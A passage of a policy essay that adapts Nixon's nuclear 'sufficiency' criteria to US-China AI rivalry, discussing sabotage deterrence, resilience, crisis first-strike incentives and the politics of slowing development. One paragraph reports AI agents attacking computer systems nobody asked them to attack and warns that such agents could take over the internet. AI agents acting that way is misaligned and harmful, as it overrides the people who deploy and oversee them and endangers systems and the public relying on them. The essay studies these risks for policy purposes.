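MAIM might also become less stable over time. The threat of sabotage works only if each country stays vulnerable to it, which neither would willingly do, since both have good reasons to protect their AI projects against theft and interference. If they succeeded, covert sabotage would no longer work, leaving only the threat of missile attack, which *Against racing to AGI* describes as dangerously unstable.

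Resilience, the central part of Mazarr's own proposal, is closer to what a second-strike capability provided. It does not require anyone to judge how close China is to superintelligence, and much of it would also protect against criminals and accidents.

But a very resilient country could also look threatening, much as Packard thought a defence of American cities would. A country with the best tools for attacking networks might use them more freely if it could also withstand any attack on its own networks. China could reasonably worry about this even if Washington meant its preparations to be purely defensive.

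### Four criteria for AI

The list below adapts Nixon's four criteria to AI. It is only an illustration.

1. The United States has high confidence that its armed forces and essential services could keep working, and respond, after the worst AI-enabled attack China could make.
2. China has no incentive to attack American AI projects or networks first in a crisis.
3. China could not use AI to do significantly more damage to the United States than it would itself suffer.
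4. American defences hold the damage from criminals, terrorists and malfunctioning AI systems to a low level.

The resilience criterion fails because nobody can say what the worst attack would be. In 1969 Smith could estimate what share of American ICBMs would survive a Soviet attack, but nobody knows how many undiscovered flaws there are in the software that runs American power stations, and each new model may find more. The government could usefully require something measurable, such as restoring electricity within three days of a complete shutdown, but this would test recovery from only one imagined attack.

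The crisis criterion has to include a danger that its nuclear version did not. In 1969 a Soviet leader had a reason to strike first if an American attack seemed likely enough. With AI, China might have a reason to attack even if it was sure that the United States would not. Suppose retaliation for an attack on American AI projects would do China 60 units of harm, and an American decisive strategic advantage would do it 100. If attacking would prevent that advantage, China would do better to attack once it thought the advantage more than 60 percent likely. Washington could raise the expected harm from retaliation by being able to retaliate, and lower the expected harm from an American advantage by showing restraint with the AI it has. It has much less control over the probability, which depends on what Chinese leaders believe about the speed of AI research and could rise if an American company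 made a confident prediction.

There is no common unit for comparing the damage each country could do with AI. Nixon's officials could count deaths and destroyed factories, although they disputed the numbers. In AI, the United States was three points ahead on one index in October 2026, scored more than twice as high in the July hacking tests and had about fourteen times as much computing power at its largest site. None of these figures measures how much damage either country could do, which also depends on how well each one protects its networks and how much it relies on them. A country with better AI could still lose more in an exchange of cyberattacks if more of its economy depended on vulnerable software.

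The criterion on small attacks is the most promising, partly because China has no obvious reason to object to it. It is also the most urgent. A large group of AI agents has already attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in what Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). The incident closely resembles an accidental nuclear launch. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could be capable of taking over the entire internet.

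This criterion breaks down for AI because an attack by a small group may not be small. A terrorist group with one nuclear missile could destroy one city, but a group with one AI model can copy it thousands of times for little more than the cost of the computers, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. The defences would also belong mostly to private companies, hospitals and local governments, so a president could not order them all to update their software quickly, as Nixon could order the Army to build Safeguard.

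### The politics of giving up a lead

Nixon accepted a loss of nuclear superiority that had already happened. The Soviet Union drew level in ICBMs the year he took office, and he could fairly blame the previous administration. An American president who accepted near-parity in AI today would be giving up a lead the country still has, at least in chips, and opponents could blame that president for whatever China did next.

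Nixon was also hard to attack as weak or sympathetic to Moscow when he settled for sufficiency, because he had made his name as an anti-communist and had campaigned on a "security gap". Donald Trump could perhaps accept a close Chinese rival in AI with less political damage than a Democrat, but he has shown no wish to do so.

Even a proposal for American companies to slow down without accepting parity has already met fierce opposition. In September 2026 Amodei called for developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Under his plan, outside evaluators would first work inside each company, then companies in democratic countries would coordinate with one another, and finally they would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US,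 China, and humanity* (2026) notes that the leaders of OpenAI and other companies also made commitments. Amodei insisted that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice the American lead, but Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, attacked the plan as a concession to Beijing and praised Trump's response on social media.

Financial pressure encouraged Nixon to show restraint, but it now discourages an American president from limiting AI. Congress paid for every missile, and by 1969 many of its members wanted to spend less. Private companies pay for most AI development and expect to profit from it. A president who decided that the United States had enough missiles could stop ordering them, but one who decided that it had enough AI would have to stop companies from building more, probably with a new law and against the wishes of many investors.

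Nixon's concession was also smaller than it looked, because the United States was still well ahead in warheads when he accepted equality in launchers. The nearest equivalent today would be for the United States to accept that Chinese models will stay close to its own, while keeping its large lead in chips. This might be the easiest form of sufficiency to win support for in Washington. China would find it harder to accept, because the United States could use its extra chips to pull ahead again whenever it chose.
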